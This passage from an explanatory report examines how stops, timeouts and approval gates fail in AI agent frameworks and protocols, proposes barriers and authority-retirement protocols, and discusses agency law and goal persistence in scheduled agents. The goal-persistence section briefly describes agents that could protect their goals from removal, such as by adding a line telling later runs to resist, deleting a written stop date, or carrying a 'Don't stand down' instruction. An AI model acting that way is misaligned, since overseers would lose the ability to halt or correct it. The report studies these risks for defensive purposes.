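| Microsoft Agent Framework | Tool acts anyway | Stops cleanly | Tool acts after the deadline |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool acts anyway | Stops cleanly | Stops asynchronous tools; rejects timeouts on blocking ones |
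| CrewAI | Tool acts anyway | Not tested | Error arrives only after the tool has acted |
| LangGraph.js (Node) | Does not apply | Tool acts anyway | Tool acts after the deadline |

A timeout is meant to stop a run without anyone pressing stop, and frameworks handle it differently. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan used Python's own deadline feature, and the tool still acted after the deadline. CrewAI has a time limit, but its error came only after the overdue work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the unwanted action still happened. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error if a developer tries to set a timeout on a blocking tool. This seems the best of these imperfect designs because the developer learns about the problem while writing the program.

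Khan's most prominent finding is that, in all five frameworks that have approval gates, another action from the same step can take effect while the agent waits for a person's consent.

Suppose that in the price check, placing an order takes three seconds and the employee presses stop after one. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, and two seconds later the supplier accepts the order. This is likely to happen more often than the job's roughly 24 active minutes a day would suggest, because people often press stop when they have just seen the agent doing something wrong, and a run is most likely to be active then. Khan rates the cancellation and timeout failures as less severe than the approval failure, partly because each lets through only the action in progress.

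The frameworks' developers never formally promised that a stop would prevent every later action. Khan infers the promise from the controls' names, the documentation and a maintainer's report of a missing barrier, and leaves it to the developers to say whether each gap is a bug or a design choice. The distinction matters little to a user whose cancelled payment could still go through.

### A workflow engine and 13 incidents

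A developer might respond by moving the agent to a workflow engine, software that records each completed step of a long job so that it can rebuild the job after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely known workflow engine. It did solve one problem in some agent frameworks, where a resumed run repeats an action it has already taken. The action took effect only once, even after Khan shut down the worker and had a new one rebuild the run from its records.

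Whether cancellation worked still depended on the tool. Temporal delivers a cancellation only to a step that regularly reports that it is still working. Temporal calls these reports heartbeats, which are unrelated to OpenClaw's wake-ups. A blocking step that sent no heartbeats acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same step with heartbeats received the cancellation and did not act. A step that overran its deadline also acted after the caller had seen the timeout. Temporal documents this behaviour.

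Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports that directly show a stop or approval control failing. Only two concern cancellation. In one, a LangGraph workflow nested inside another did not stop when the user cancelled the run. In the other, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. Five of the remaining reports are about approvals and six are about repeated work. Other users asked how to stop a running agent at all.

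Two reports are very few for such widely used software, and Khan treats the 13 as a lower bound, not a rate. Late actions may be under-reported because a user who sees "cancelled" may never check what happened next. But the number is equally consistent with late actions being uncommon, or common and mostly harmless.

### A gate in front of every action

Khan proposes a repair called SoundGate, which leaves the frameworks unchanged. It is a small separate program from which every tool must request permission just before acting. The tool submits an identifier for its run and a key for the action, and proceeds only if the gate returns "release". Once someone cancels a run, the gate refuses all later requests from it, so a leftover thread may keep computing but can't place the order.

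In Khan's tests, the gate blocked the late actions in all six frameworks. It also has to let legitimate work through, and on 20 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, it released all 20 changes the agent tried to make, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change. Although the gate is a small program, randomised testing and formal checking each exposed an error during development, one of which could have released the same action twice.

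Whoever connects the price check to such a gate has to decide what counts as a run. If each hourly firing has its own identifier, cancelling the ten o'clock run doesn't stop the eleven o'clock run. If all the firings share an identifier, one cancellation stops the whole job. The gate also releases each key only once per run, so with a shared identifier the choice of key limits how often the company can order. With the key "reorder, week 12", the gate would release the first order on a night of low prices and block the other nine. With the key "reorder", it would never release a second order under that job.

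The guarantee covers only tools that request permission from the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one, its actions bypass the gate without warning. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time anyone uses it. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions. The gate also can't recall an action it has released, such as a payment request on its way to the bank.

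### Cancellation as a request

A framework can at least monitor the tools it runs itself, but when an agent hands a job to another company's server, the agent can only request that the server stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, handles long jobs through an extension that the Agentic AI Foundation describes as part of the specification of 28 July 2026. The server returns a task number, and the agent's program checks back until the result is ready.

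Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a cancel request only signals that the sender would like the work to end. The server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may still show as working afterward and may end as completed. The program that sent the request may delete its records of the task immediately, and it can follow the rules without ever checking whether the job stopped.

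With cooperative cancellation, a cancel request only sends a signal, and the running code has to check for it and stop itself. In Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit, for example, a tool carries on if its code never checks for the signal.

A caller learns even less under A2A, an open standard that lets agents from different makers work together. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a caller delegate work to an agent without any access to its internals. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a developer reference for the cancel command, if an agent supports cancellation, a caller who cancels a task should expect no more updates on it. But an agent that kept working without reporting would also send no updates, so the caller can't tell from their absence whether the work has stopped.

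The designers had good reason not to require every cancellation to succeed, because a server can't stop a payment that a bank has already accepted. Zhu and Wang accept this limit and conclude that an acknowledgement is only one input in determining whether the work has ended.

### The message already in the queue

Zhu and Wang's own example, in which a queued message survives a cancellation, is worth following in detail because every sign available to the user is accurate. In the purchasing department, it might go like this:

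- At 10:00, the price check reserves 200 parts with the supplier and puts a message in the order system's queue: "confirm this reservation".
- At 10:05, the employee cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement. IT revokes the agent's access token, and the agent's process exits.
- At 10:07, a worker program takes the message from the queue and confirms the reservation through its own account with the supplier.

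The acknowledgement shows that a server received the request. The revocation closes one token, which the worker doesn't use. The exit ends one process, which had already finished its part. None of the three affects the message, and collecting more evidence of the same type wouldn't help.

Zhu and Wang present this as an argument and didn't observe it in a company's systems. But nothing in it is unusual. Companies use durable queues so that work will survive, as it does here, when the program that requested it goes away.

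Shutting down the worker as well would stop purchasing's order, but it could also stop orders that nobody has cancelled, such as those the worker confirms for the maintenance department. Leaving it running would let it complete an order on authority that purchasing has withdrawn.

### Retiring an authority step by step

The protocol that Zhu and Wang propose ends one source of authority and leaves the others in place. In the example, purchasing and maintenance are separate sources. Stopping purchasing's price check takes five steps:

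1. Retire the authority. A central ledger permanently records that purchasing's current authority has ended. From then on, nobody can use it to grant new permissions or widen old ones. The same entry fixes which systems the stop must cover and which messages are already in transit. Work that already has permission can still act at this stage.
2. Find the work that depends on it. Every job, credential, queued message and timer carries a record of the authority it is using, so the protocol can pick out those that rely on purchasing.
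3. Block it at each point of effect. Every system that can turn a request into a real action, such as the order system, puts up a barrier against the retired authority. If the system accepted a request before the barrier went up, the request stands and the system issues a receipt for it. It refuses any later one.
4. Account for the messages in transit. Each message has a unique number and must have exactly one recorded ending: a known piece of work accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
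5. Give a verdict. The protocol answers "stopped" only if every system on the list has supplied complete evidence. It answers "not stopped" if the evidence shows something still live, and "cannot tell" if there is no such finding but evidence is missing or contradictory.

The ledger numbers each period of authority, much as the old remedy for orphans numbered epochs. Here, though, the other machines don't have to find and kill the old work, because the order system refuses its requests.

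Step 4 is needed because both systems can report accurately and still miss a message. The sending system might report that it has nothing to send just before it sends something, and the receiving system might report an empty queue just before that message arrives. Matching the messages' unique numbers reveals the missed message and prevents the end of one message from being counted as the end of another.

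In the example, the ledger entry at 10:05 would list the queued message. If the order system's barrier took effect at 10:06, the worker's attempt at 10:07 would fail. If the barrier took effect at 10:08, the order would stand, but the employee would get a receipt for 200 parts rather than an unexpected delivery. In both cases, the protocol could correctly report "stopped" once the remaining evidence was in, because "stopped" means only that the retired authority can cause nothing new. Returning the parts would be a new action that needed its own authority.

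A verdict of "cannot tell" never changes to "stopped" just because time has passed. This rule is useful even without the rest of the protocol, because a program that gets no answer to a cancel request could easily time out after a minute and report that the task was cancelled.

### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, all on a local machine. In the most informative group, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the intervention came. With cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the request but the action still took effect, in both cases. Retiring the authority without a barrier didn't prevent the action in the one case tested. With both measures in place, the barrier refused the action in two cases out of two. It also refused the action after a restart, and when another program had opened the ledger before the stop and might have acted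 on an outdated copy.

In the two cases with missing evidence, the answer was correctly "cannot tell". A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed to look genuine.

The perfect score shows that the program does what its designers intended. They also wrote the cases and set the expected results, and the actions were entries in a local ledger, with no real queue, bank or supplier involved. The comparison between the barrier and cancellation alone is still useful because it shows which part of the protocol stops late actions. In Khan's results, too, late actions stopped only when something checked them at the point where they would take effect. Zhu and Wang treat an outside gate like Khan's as one component their protocol could use.

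Their mathematical proofs cover more than the tests but depend on demanding assumptions. The list of systems must be complete, every action must pass through a system with a barrier, and every piece of work must carry a record of whose authority it uses. A company without a list of its agents can't meet the first assumption.

If a supplier's website has no barrier, no enforced deadline and no reliable way to check what is still pending, the answer stays at "cannot tell" indefinitely. A better protocol wouldn't help, because the website looks the same from outside whether or not an order is pending. The company would do better to route all orders through its own purchasing system and put the barrier there. Once that system accepts an order, the order counts as done and has a receipt.

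### Does a stop reach spawned agents?

If a task has started other agents, a stop reaches them only if each agent or framework in the chain passes it on. The nested LangGraph workflow that kept running is one documented failure, and Khan also found user complaints that a cancellation had not reached the deepest active agent. There is little evidence beyond such reports. Khan's cancellation tests each involve a tool in progress and don't measure how far a stop travels through a tree of agents.

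Small failure rates add up when there are many helpers. Suppose a purchasing agent has 20 persistent helpers, each with a 95 per cent chance of receiving and obeying a stop. The chance that all 20 stop is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. On average one helper would carry on, and the employee would have no particular reason to look for it.

Ownership also limits how far a stop can go. Reid and colleagues point out that a single organisation can reach every agent in a system it governs, but loses that reach once several organisations put agents into a shared environment. If the purchasing agent hires another company's agent through A2A, the employee can ask that agent to cancel. The other company decides whether its agent has helpers and whether it passes the request on to them. OpenAI's requirement that delegated agents respect a request to stop applies at most to its own models.

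A barrier at the point of effect avoids much of this problem because it works even on helpers that never received the stop. If all 20 must buy through the company's order system, one barrier there blocks every purchase. But the helpers would keep running up costs. At the 73 cents sami paid for each start, their 480 checks a day would cost about $350 even if no order went through. Someone would still have to find and delete their schedules.

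### Stopping work that others want

Stopping everything downstream of a cancelled task is probably right for one-off helpers with a single parent, since nobody else is waiting for their results, but it causes problems when agents share a helper. If maintenance and purchasing rely on the same price-checking helper, cancelling purchasing's task and everything below it would leave maintenance without price reports. Maintenance might not find out until it ran short of parts.

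The old reincarnation remedy is just as indiscriminate, since it kills everything from an earlier epoch. Walker's algorithm avoids this mistake, but it only has to determine whether the caller has died. That is easier than handling a shared helper, whose two callers may both be alive and disagree about whether the work should continue.

Zhu and Wang handle this by recording whose authority each piece of work needs. A price report that either department may request needs authority from purchasing or maintenance, while a large order that both must approve needs authority from both. When purchasing retires its authority, the report can continue under maintenance's authority, but the order has to end. A record that only listed both departments would not distinguish these cases, so following it would mean either stopping the report or letting the order through.

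Even the report does not continue automatically. The system has to check that maintenance's authority is current and switch the work over in a single operation, without changing or widening what it does. Without that switch, cancelled work could easily be kept running by relabelling it. Zhu and Wang tested each situation once. The switch succeeded when either authority was enough, and the barrier refused an action that needed both but came with only one.

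Without such records, whoever stops a shared helper has to find out another way who else uses it. A scream test, which means pausing the helper and waiting for complaints, can help, but the pause has to last longer than the gap between uses. If maintenance looks at the prices once a quarter, it may still need them even if it doesn't complain during a month-long pause.

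## Does an instruction's authority end by itself when its principal leaves or dies?

In law, a human agent's authority ends when the principal dies, though usually only once the agent learns of the death. A scheduled job, by contrast, keeps running if the employee behind it dies or leaves. Unless somebody stops it, the price check will run until something breaks or it reaches an end set beforehand.

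### When a human agent's authority ends

The common law of agency, developed mostly by courts in English-speaking countries, governs people who act on behalf of others. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under their control. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to act.

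Because the test applies at the time of acting, a buyer with a standing order to restock needs authority afresh for each purchase, and can have it on Monday and lack it on Friday. Under the Restatement, these events can end it:

| Event | When the agent's actual authority ends |
|---|---|
| An individual principal dies | When the agent has notice of the death |
| An individual principal loses mental capacity | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it |
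| The principal withdraws the authority | When the agent has notice |
| Circumstances change | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree |
| An organisation that is the principal closes | When it ceases to exist or begins to wind up, except as other law provides |

Suppose a sole trader employs a human buyer. The trader dies on Monday, and the buyer orders parts on Tuesday and hears of the death on Wednesday. The buyer still had authority on Tuesday, so the trader's estate has to pay for that order. The buyer's authority ended on Wednesday. But if the buyer places another order on Thursday, a supplier who hasn't heard of the death could probably still hold the estate to it, because the death affects the supplier's rights only once the supplier has notice of it.

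Courts used to be stricter. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case of 1889, the court held that death revoked an agent's authority instantly, so the agent's later act was void and the estate owed nothing, even though the other party didn't know of the death. "There can be no agent where there is no principal," the court wrote, while allowing some exceptions. The old rule placed the loss on whoever had dealt with the agent, while the notice rule places it on the estate, so either rule may make someone pay who did nothing wrong.

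A principal's death does not undo what the agent has already finished. In the Michigan case *In re Est of Eugene T Capuzzi MD* (2004), the court reasoned that once an agent has completed every necessary step, the third party must carry out the direction as if the principal had given it. If a trader's buying agent places an order at ten o'clock and the trader dies five minutes later, the supplier should still ship the parts.

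A power of attorney, a document in which one person (the principal) authorizes another to act for them, originally ended when the principal lost mental capacity, which is when many people would most need it. According to *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a law review article, states began changing this by statute in 1954, starting with Virginia. A durable power of attorney stays in force after the principal loses capacity. Alabama's statute, which the Mississippi Secretary of State reproduces, now makes every power of attorney durable unless the document expressly provides otherwise.

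A durable power of attorney survives the principal's incapacity but not the principal's death. According to a commentary from the Iowa Legislature, the uniform act on durable powers validated acts after the principal's death only if the agent acted in good faith and without actual knowledge of the death. Under the Virginia Code, such acts bind the principal's successors. Virginia also lets the authority continue however long ago the principal signed the document, unless the document sets a limit. Authority can therefore legally outlast a principal's ability to supervise, but this arrangement depends on a human agent who owes the principal loyalty and has to stop on learning of the death. A scheduled job also continues through its owner's coma by default, but nobody chose that and nobody owes those duties.

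### Why the notice rule doesn't fit software

A computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary, according to the textbook author Kleinberger (2011). *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives as one reason that software, unlike a human agent, does not consent to the principal's control. So the price check never had legal authority of its own that could end.

Treating the job as a human agent would not help much. Under the rule, the job's authority would last until it had notice of the death, and a timer cannot receive notice. Even if one AI instance read about the death, the next would not have that information without a note. If notice to the software were the only test, the estate could remain liable for new orders indefinitely.

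Notice to the supplier works much better. After actual authority ends, an agent can still have apparent authority, which lasts as long as the other party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the agent may act. A letter to the supplier ends that belief. If an executor can't find the job or log in to the machine it runs on, writing to the companies the job buys from may be the most useful step.

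The rule about changed circumstances fits better in principle. A human buyer who finds the office empty and the product discontinued should conclude that the orders are no longer wanted. Anthropic's request that Claude bring work to a close when no human knows it is continuing has a similar aim. But an instance running the price check rarely learns such facts.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to borrow from agency law. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify problems with AI agents, including their discretion and loyalty, and argues that the usual solutions have limits. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats the law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering, rather than as rules to apply directly to software. For example, a supplier's server can refuse any request outside an agent's permission, which Desai and Riedl consider arguably stronger than the discipline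 the law imposes on humans. This approach seems more practical when the principal has died, since a server can enforce an end date on a program that the threat of a lawsuit can't deter.

### Who answers for a late order?

American law has long held that a contract can be valid even though a program made it. The U.S. Code calls such a program an electronic agent and defines the term broadly enough to include the price check. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, nobody can challenge a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Minnesota Statutes (2025) add that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. These rules stop a buyer from refusing to pay just because nobody was watching, but they don't determine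 which person is the buyer.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL), covers how to attribute an automated system's actions to a person. It binds nobody until a country adopts it. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they haven't, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the official guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not know about the individual order, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

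If the employee who set up the price check has left, the order is almost certainly the company's, because the company still exists, its account pays for the parts and its warehouse receives them. The former employee no longer controls the job or gains from it. The case would be less clear if the employee had set the job up on a personal account with a personal card, because the person who deployed the system and the organisation that benefited would then be different.

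*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two defences that principals usually raise, that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. A company that wanted to refuse a late order would probably try both. It could truthfully say that software is not an agent and that the employee's authority ended on the last day of work. The supplier could reply that the company had accepted and paid for identical orders for months and never announced a change. If the warehouse knowingly kept the parts, the company may also have ratified the order, meaning it approved the order afterwards. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that ratification will be relevant to AI agents.

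The employer can't blame the software either. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that a recent California law stops defendants from asserting that AI caused the harm. The firm expects courts generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible, but describes the law as unsettled.

Death is a harder case because the person who used the system no longer exists. If the sole trader had used the price check instead of a human buyer, the *Weber* rule would free the estate, while the modern rules on good faith would protect a supplier who did not know of the death. Those rules concern human agents, but their reasoning carries over because the supplier is equally innocent in both cases. The estate would therefore probably have to pay for orders placed before the supplier learned of the death. An executor who found the job and chose to leave it running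 would look like its new user and could be more directly liable for later orders.

The supplier's position weakens if the orders are obviously wrong. Under an optional rule in the Model Law, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known it was unexpected. Ten orders for 200 parts in one night might meet that test, although a supplier with automated order processing might say that nobody there saw them.

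The agent's developer may also share responsibility. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee argues that agency law lacks the tools to deal with "shadow principals", companies that keep influencing an agent while it acts for a user. After the user's death, the company that hosts the job may be the only party still able to stop it. The Model Law does not settle what the host owes, but it preserves any claim the user has against a provider.

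### Why closing an account may leave the agent running

When the employee leaves, the IT department normally disables their account in the company's login system. Whether this stops the price check depends on whose identity the agent presents to the order system.

If the agent borrows the employee's access, the order system should refuse it once the account is closed, though a token issued earlier may still work until it expires. If the agent has its own key, the order system only checks whether that key is on its list, so disabling the employee's account doesn't affect the agent's access. If the employee registered the agent directly on the supplier's website, the company's login system isn't involved, and only the supplier can close that account.

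Agents often have their own keys because a job that depends on one person's login can fail when that person changes a password or moves to another team, and because its actions look like that person's own in the records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, advises companies not to tie an agent's management too tightly to one user. Following this advice makes a job more reliable, but it also means the job no longer stops by accident when its owner leaves.

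South proposes giving the agent its own departure procedure. The company should delete the agent's identity, signal every connected system to remove the agent from its access list, and transfer or shut down whatever the agent owns. Revoking its current keys is not enough, since its registration and other systems' trust in it may survive. An experimental extension to the standard that companies use for creating and removing staff accounts would cover agents too. The signal reaches only systems that support it, and a small supplier's website may not.

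Another proposal is a token that names both the person who delegated the work and the agent that does it. An order system could then reject the price check because the employee was gone, while its records still distinguished the employee from the agent. This is harder when permission passes down a chain, because some tokens let their holder create a narrower version for a helper without contacting the issuer. If the company withdraws the original, no mechanism immediately notifies the services that accept the narrower versions. South considers this problem largely unsolved.

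### Endings that need nobody to act

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, like the seven-day limit on Claude Code's loops. After that date, either the scheduler stops starting runs or the order system refuses the key. Enforcing the date in the order system is better because it also stops copies of the job that IT doesn't know about. However, a fixed date ends the job whether or not anyone still needs the parts.

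A renewable credential works better because it lapses after a set period unless someone extends it, so the arrangement can end even if the person responsible has died or left. But login systems commonly let software exchange an expiring token for a fresh one, and long tasks rely on this to avoid failing halfway. If the price check can renew its own access indefinitely, the short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token but doesn't end an abandoned job, so renewal has to require a person at some point.

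South also suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A credential limited to three orders would stop the ten duplicate purchases on a night of low prices after the third, while one that expired in 90 days would allow all ten. The hourly price checks could continue, since checking a price costs nothing at the supplier.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, combine several of these ideas in AgentBound, a design published in June. It separates the long-term decision to allow a job from the short-lived permission to act:

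1. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent and sets its widest scope, its schedule and a fixed expiry date. Nobody can place an order with this document alone.
2. When a run is due, the system checks the standing delegation and fetches the latest version of the owner's rules.
3. The system creates a task delegation for that run, which expires soon afterwards and records which version of the rules applies.
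4. Before the agent acts, the system compares the proposed action with the delegation, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the supplier's site, such as whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest of the three results decides whether the action goes ahead, waits for a person or fails.

A thief who copied the ten o'clock permission could use it only briefly. If the owner required a person to approve every order, that rule would apply from the next run without anyone editing the job. An abandoned price check could then keep reading prices but could not buy anything, because nobody would approve the order.

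The design published by Kaul and colleagues does not check whether the owner is still there. After the owner dies, a standing delegation keeps issuing a new permission every hour until it expires or someone revokes it. The owner also has to sign the rules, so if the owner was an employee who has left, the company can't change them until it transfers that role. It would be safer for the company to hold the signing key from the start. Kaul and colleagues have described a benchmark but not yet published results, and the protection covers only actions that pass through their checkpoint.

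Designers could instead try to detect the death. Hu and Fangting describe a fictional standard that does this for agents on a blockchain. Once a registry records the owner's death, a named heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, a community vote follows. They point out that a thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or suppress the report of a real death. A contract that transfers valuable property when a particular person dies could even give someone a motive for murder. Hu and Fangting add more witnesses, a period for objections and a delay before any transfer, but an agent could still hire people to pose as its verified human heir. Renewal avoids most of this trouble because it needs no proof of death. An attacker would have to fake a sign of life, and would gain only one more renewal period.

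### Ownerless agents and quiet projects

Some platforms look for signs that a task's owner has gone. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (August 2025) announced a dashboard that lists agents whose creators have left the organisation. Administrators can review, block or delete each agent, and Microsoft planned to let them assign a new owner from October. At launch, blocking and deletion worked only for agents made with two of Microsoft's own agent-building tools.

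Searching for agents whose creators have left helps a company find them but doesn't end any of them automatically. The search would also miss a forgotten job whose creator still works there. Before deleting an agent, administrators can run a scream test, which means blocking it and seeing whether anyone complains.

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, goes further and disables schedules. As of 2025, it disabled scheduled jobs in a public project after 60 days without activity. In a project belonging to an organisation, it also disabled a schedule when the last person to edit it left the organisation. The second rule would have taken effect as soon as the employee left. The first is easier to defeat. Developers have published add-ons that make automatic changes so that an inactive project appears active, and an AI agent that regularly saved its work to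 the project could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Government guidance is more general. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues define authorisation as something that has to remain correct throughout an agent's life, supported by controls for revoking it, but their definition sets no period after which permission should lapse. They also list the risk that agents become standing entities, accumulating resources, reputation and information beyond what any single deployment decision covered. Retiring the price check therefore means dealing with its supplier account and order history as well as its schedule.

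They also warn that an organisation can't reverse an action alone once it has reached another organisation, and that any remedy then takes as long as people or legal processes need. That is a good reason to decide when an instruction will end before the employee who gave it leaves. The company could cancel a forgotten schedule in seconds, but returning 2,000 unwanted parts might take weeks.

### What an automatic ending costs

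Every automatic ending will sometimes stop a job that people rely on. Suppose that an owner who still wants a job misses 2 per cent of renewal requests, because of holidays or a full inbox. The choice of renewal period then involves this trade-off:

| Renewal period | Requests a year | Chance of missing at least one in a year | Average time the job continues after its owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
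| 7 days | 52 | 65% | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 22% | 15 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 8% | 45 days |
| 1 year | 1 | 2% | 6 months |

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and real owners might do worse as requests multiply. South warns that people who face a stream of approval requests begin to approve them without reading. An owner with 50 agents on weekly renewal would get about ten requests each working day, and would soon renew forgotten jobs along with the useful ones. Longer renewal periods would mean fewer requests and might therefore lead to better decisions, though each abandoned job would run for longer.

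Ending a task by mistake does more harm when no one is told, because a price check that has lapsed looks the same as one with nothing to report. A warning before the deadline helps, but not if it goes to the departed employee's closed mailbox. Both the warning and the notice that the task has ended should go to a shared address or to whoever holds the employee's role.

A job can also end in stages. When a renewal fails, the job could first lose its power to buy but keep reporting low prices for another month. Anyone who needs the parts can then place the order and renew the job. If nobody responds, the schedule ends too. Each stage takes a little more work to build, and the reports are useful only if someone reads them, but a missed email no longer stops the supply of parts without warning.

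### The price check after the employee leaves

Suppose the employee leaves on 30 April, and the order system would accept the job's purchases until something changed. The company's arrangements would lead to different results:

| Arrangement | What happens after 30 April | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The job uses the employee's own access, and IT closes the account | Orders fail at once or when the current token expires | The warehouse may not know that reordering has stopped |
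| The job has its own key with no end date | It continues until something breaks or someone finds it | The company probably has to pay for every order |
| The key expires on 31 December | Up to 5,880 more runs | It also ends if the new buyer relies on it |
| A person must renew the key on 30 June | Up to 1,464 more runs | A new buyer who misses the request loses the job |
| The key allows three more orders | The checks continue, but a fourth order fails | The limit may block an order that the warehouse needs |
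| AgentBound, with approval required for orders | Prices are still read, but orders wait for a person | The company needs someone else who can approve orders and sign the rules |
| A list of ownerless agents, as in Microsoft's tools | The job continues until an administrator acts | It helps only if someone checks the list |
| A schedule that ends with its last editor, as on GitHub | The next run doesn't start | The job stops even if the whole department uses it |

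For this job, a sensible combination would be a key that the purchasing manager has to renew every quarter, a limit of three orders between renewals, and warnings sent to a shared mailbox. If the employee left just after a renewal and nobody else remembered the job, it could run for about 90 more days and buy at most 600 parts, which the company would still have to pay for.

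## Is this goal persistence without a persisting agent?

The price check is only partly a case of goal persistence without a persisting agent. It pursues one outcome for months, although no instance of the model working on it lasts more than about a minute, but it lacks other features that people expect of a lasting goal. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for judging whether an AI system keeps its identity over time, defines goal persistence as the ability to sustain objectives until completion, revision or expiry. It argues that today's language models fall short because they rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt. But a scheduled job uses the same prompt every hour, so 720 instances rebuild the same objective.

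### Four tests for a persisting goal

Someone with a long-term goal normally shows four things, which can come apart in software:

- **Constancy:** the system pursues the same outcome over time.
- **Adjustment:** it changes its means when it meets an obstacle.
- **Release:** it drops the pursuit when the point of it has gone.
- **Protection:** it acts to stop others from removing the goal.

Constancy and adjustment are enough for goal persistence in the ordinary sense. Release shows whether the goal responds to reasons, and protection shows whether other people can still take it away. A person can pass all four tests. For example, someone looking for a flat might ignore every friend who tells them to stop, then give up the search once they find a flat.

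| System | Constancy | Adjustment | Release | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script on a timer | Passes | Fails, because it repeats the steps its author wrote | Fails, unless its author coded an end condition | Fails |
| Scheduled prompt that a new instance reads each time | Passes while the text stays the same | Passes within a run; across runs only through notes | Possible, if the instance can see that the point has gone and can delete the job | Fails by default |
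| Heartbeat agent that edits its own checklist | Uncertain, because an edit can change the outcome | Passes, and the changes carry over | Possible, by deleting an entry | Possible, by adding a line that tells later runs to resist |
| Self-funding agent | Passes while the money lasts | Passes, within the limits of its tools | Partial: some Spore.fun agents ended themselves, but under a fixed rule | Partial: sealed hardware shields it, but its developers chose that |

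If the supplier moves its prices to a new page, the script keeps reading the old page every hour and finds nothing. An instance with a web browser can look for the new page, but unless it writes the address down, the next instance has to find the page again. The heartbeat agent can put the new address in its checklist. It can also rewrite the entry so loosely that, a few edits later, the agent is comparing suppliers of something else.

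How far an agent can rewrite its own aims depends on the software around the model. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects for building AI assistants and companions. In these projects, code creates an occasion to act, for example with a timer, and the model decides what to do. Whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. An agent could therefore reinterpret or delete a "Stop in March" line in its checklist, while an end date in the scheduler holds whatever the model concludes. Feng and colleagues didn't run the projects, so their findings concern what the designs permit, not how often agents overstep a written limit.

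To pass the test for protection, a system would have to respond to attempts to remove it, for instance by copying its schedule elsewhere after an administrator deleted it. Being hard to remove is not enough, since the abandoned PlugX worm was very hard to remove, and so is a cloud task that nobody can find, but neither does anything different when somebody tries to remove it.

Constancy can also be easy to measure but mean little. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes a persistence score. The tester starts an agent repeatedly, from saved memory or from the same core prompt, asks each time who it is and what its current goal is, and averages how similar the successive answers are. The price check would probably score close to the maximum, because each instance could repeat the sentence it had just read, and a script that printed its own instruction could do the same. The score would usefully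 detect drift in the heartbeat agent's checklist, but it measures what agents report about their goals, not what they do when an obstacle appears.

It also helps to separate the goal from the other things that last. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of persistence, including resumable tasks, memory of past events, and continuing permission to act. It recommends reporting on each one separately. The price check has a resumable task and continuing permission but almost no memory, which is enough for constancy and for spending money.

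### The employee as the owner of the goal

A goal normally belongs to somebody. In the price check, the simplest answer is that the goal belongs to the employee and everything else is equipment, like the timer a cook uses when boiling eggs.

Philosophers discuss this in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. On a common view, written words are about a supplier only because people use them that way, so the words' intentionality derives from the people's. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate the view in *Intentionality* with an encyclopedia that somebody turns into a question-answering computer. On this view, however clever its answers seem, the machine is still a tool, and its only goals come from its users.

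This answer explains why the price check can make mistakes. When ten instances each place an order on a night of low prices, nine of the orders are wrong because the employee wanted only one, but the sentence "Reorder when it falls below our limit" doesn't show that.

The employee's death does not refute it either, since a will is still about the house after its author has died. Cases where someone else takes over the instruction are harder. Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. They argue that whether the machine detects Panamanian coins or mistakes them for quarters depends on whether somebody in Panama chose it for that job. If it arrived there by accident, its first sale does not give it a new purpose. Similarly, a new buyer who discovers the price check and decides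 to keep it gives it a new purpose, even if the wording stays the same. If nobody discovers it, its only purpose comes from someone who may no longer care about the parts.

The answer is weakest where no person clearly wrote the instruction. MJ Rathbun's personality file contained the line "Don't stand down", and its operator does not know whether they or the agent added it. If the agent added it, one could still trace the line back to the operator, who let the agent edit the file, but the operator would have supplied the permission and very little of the goal.

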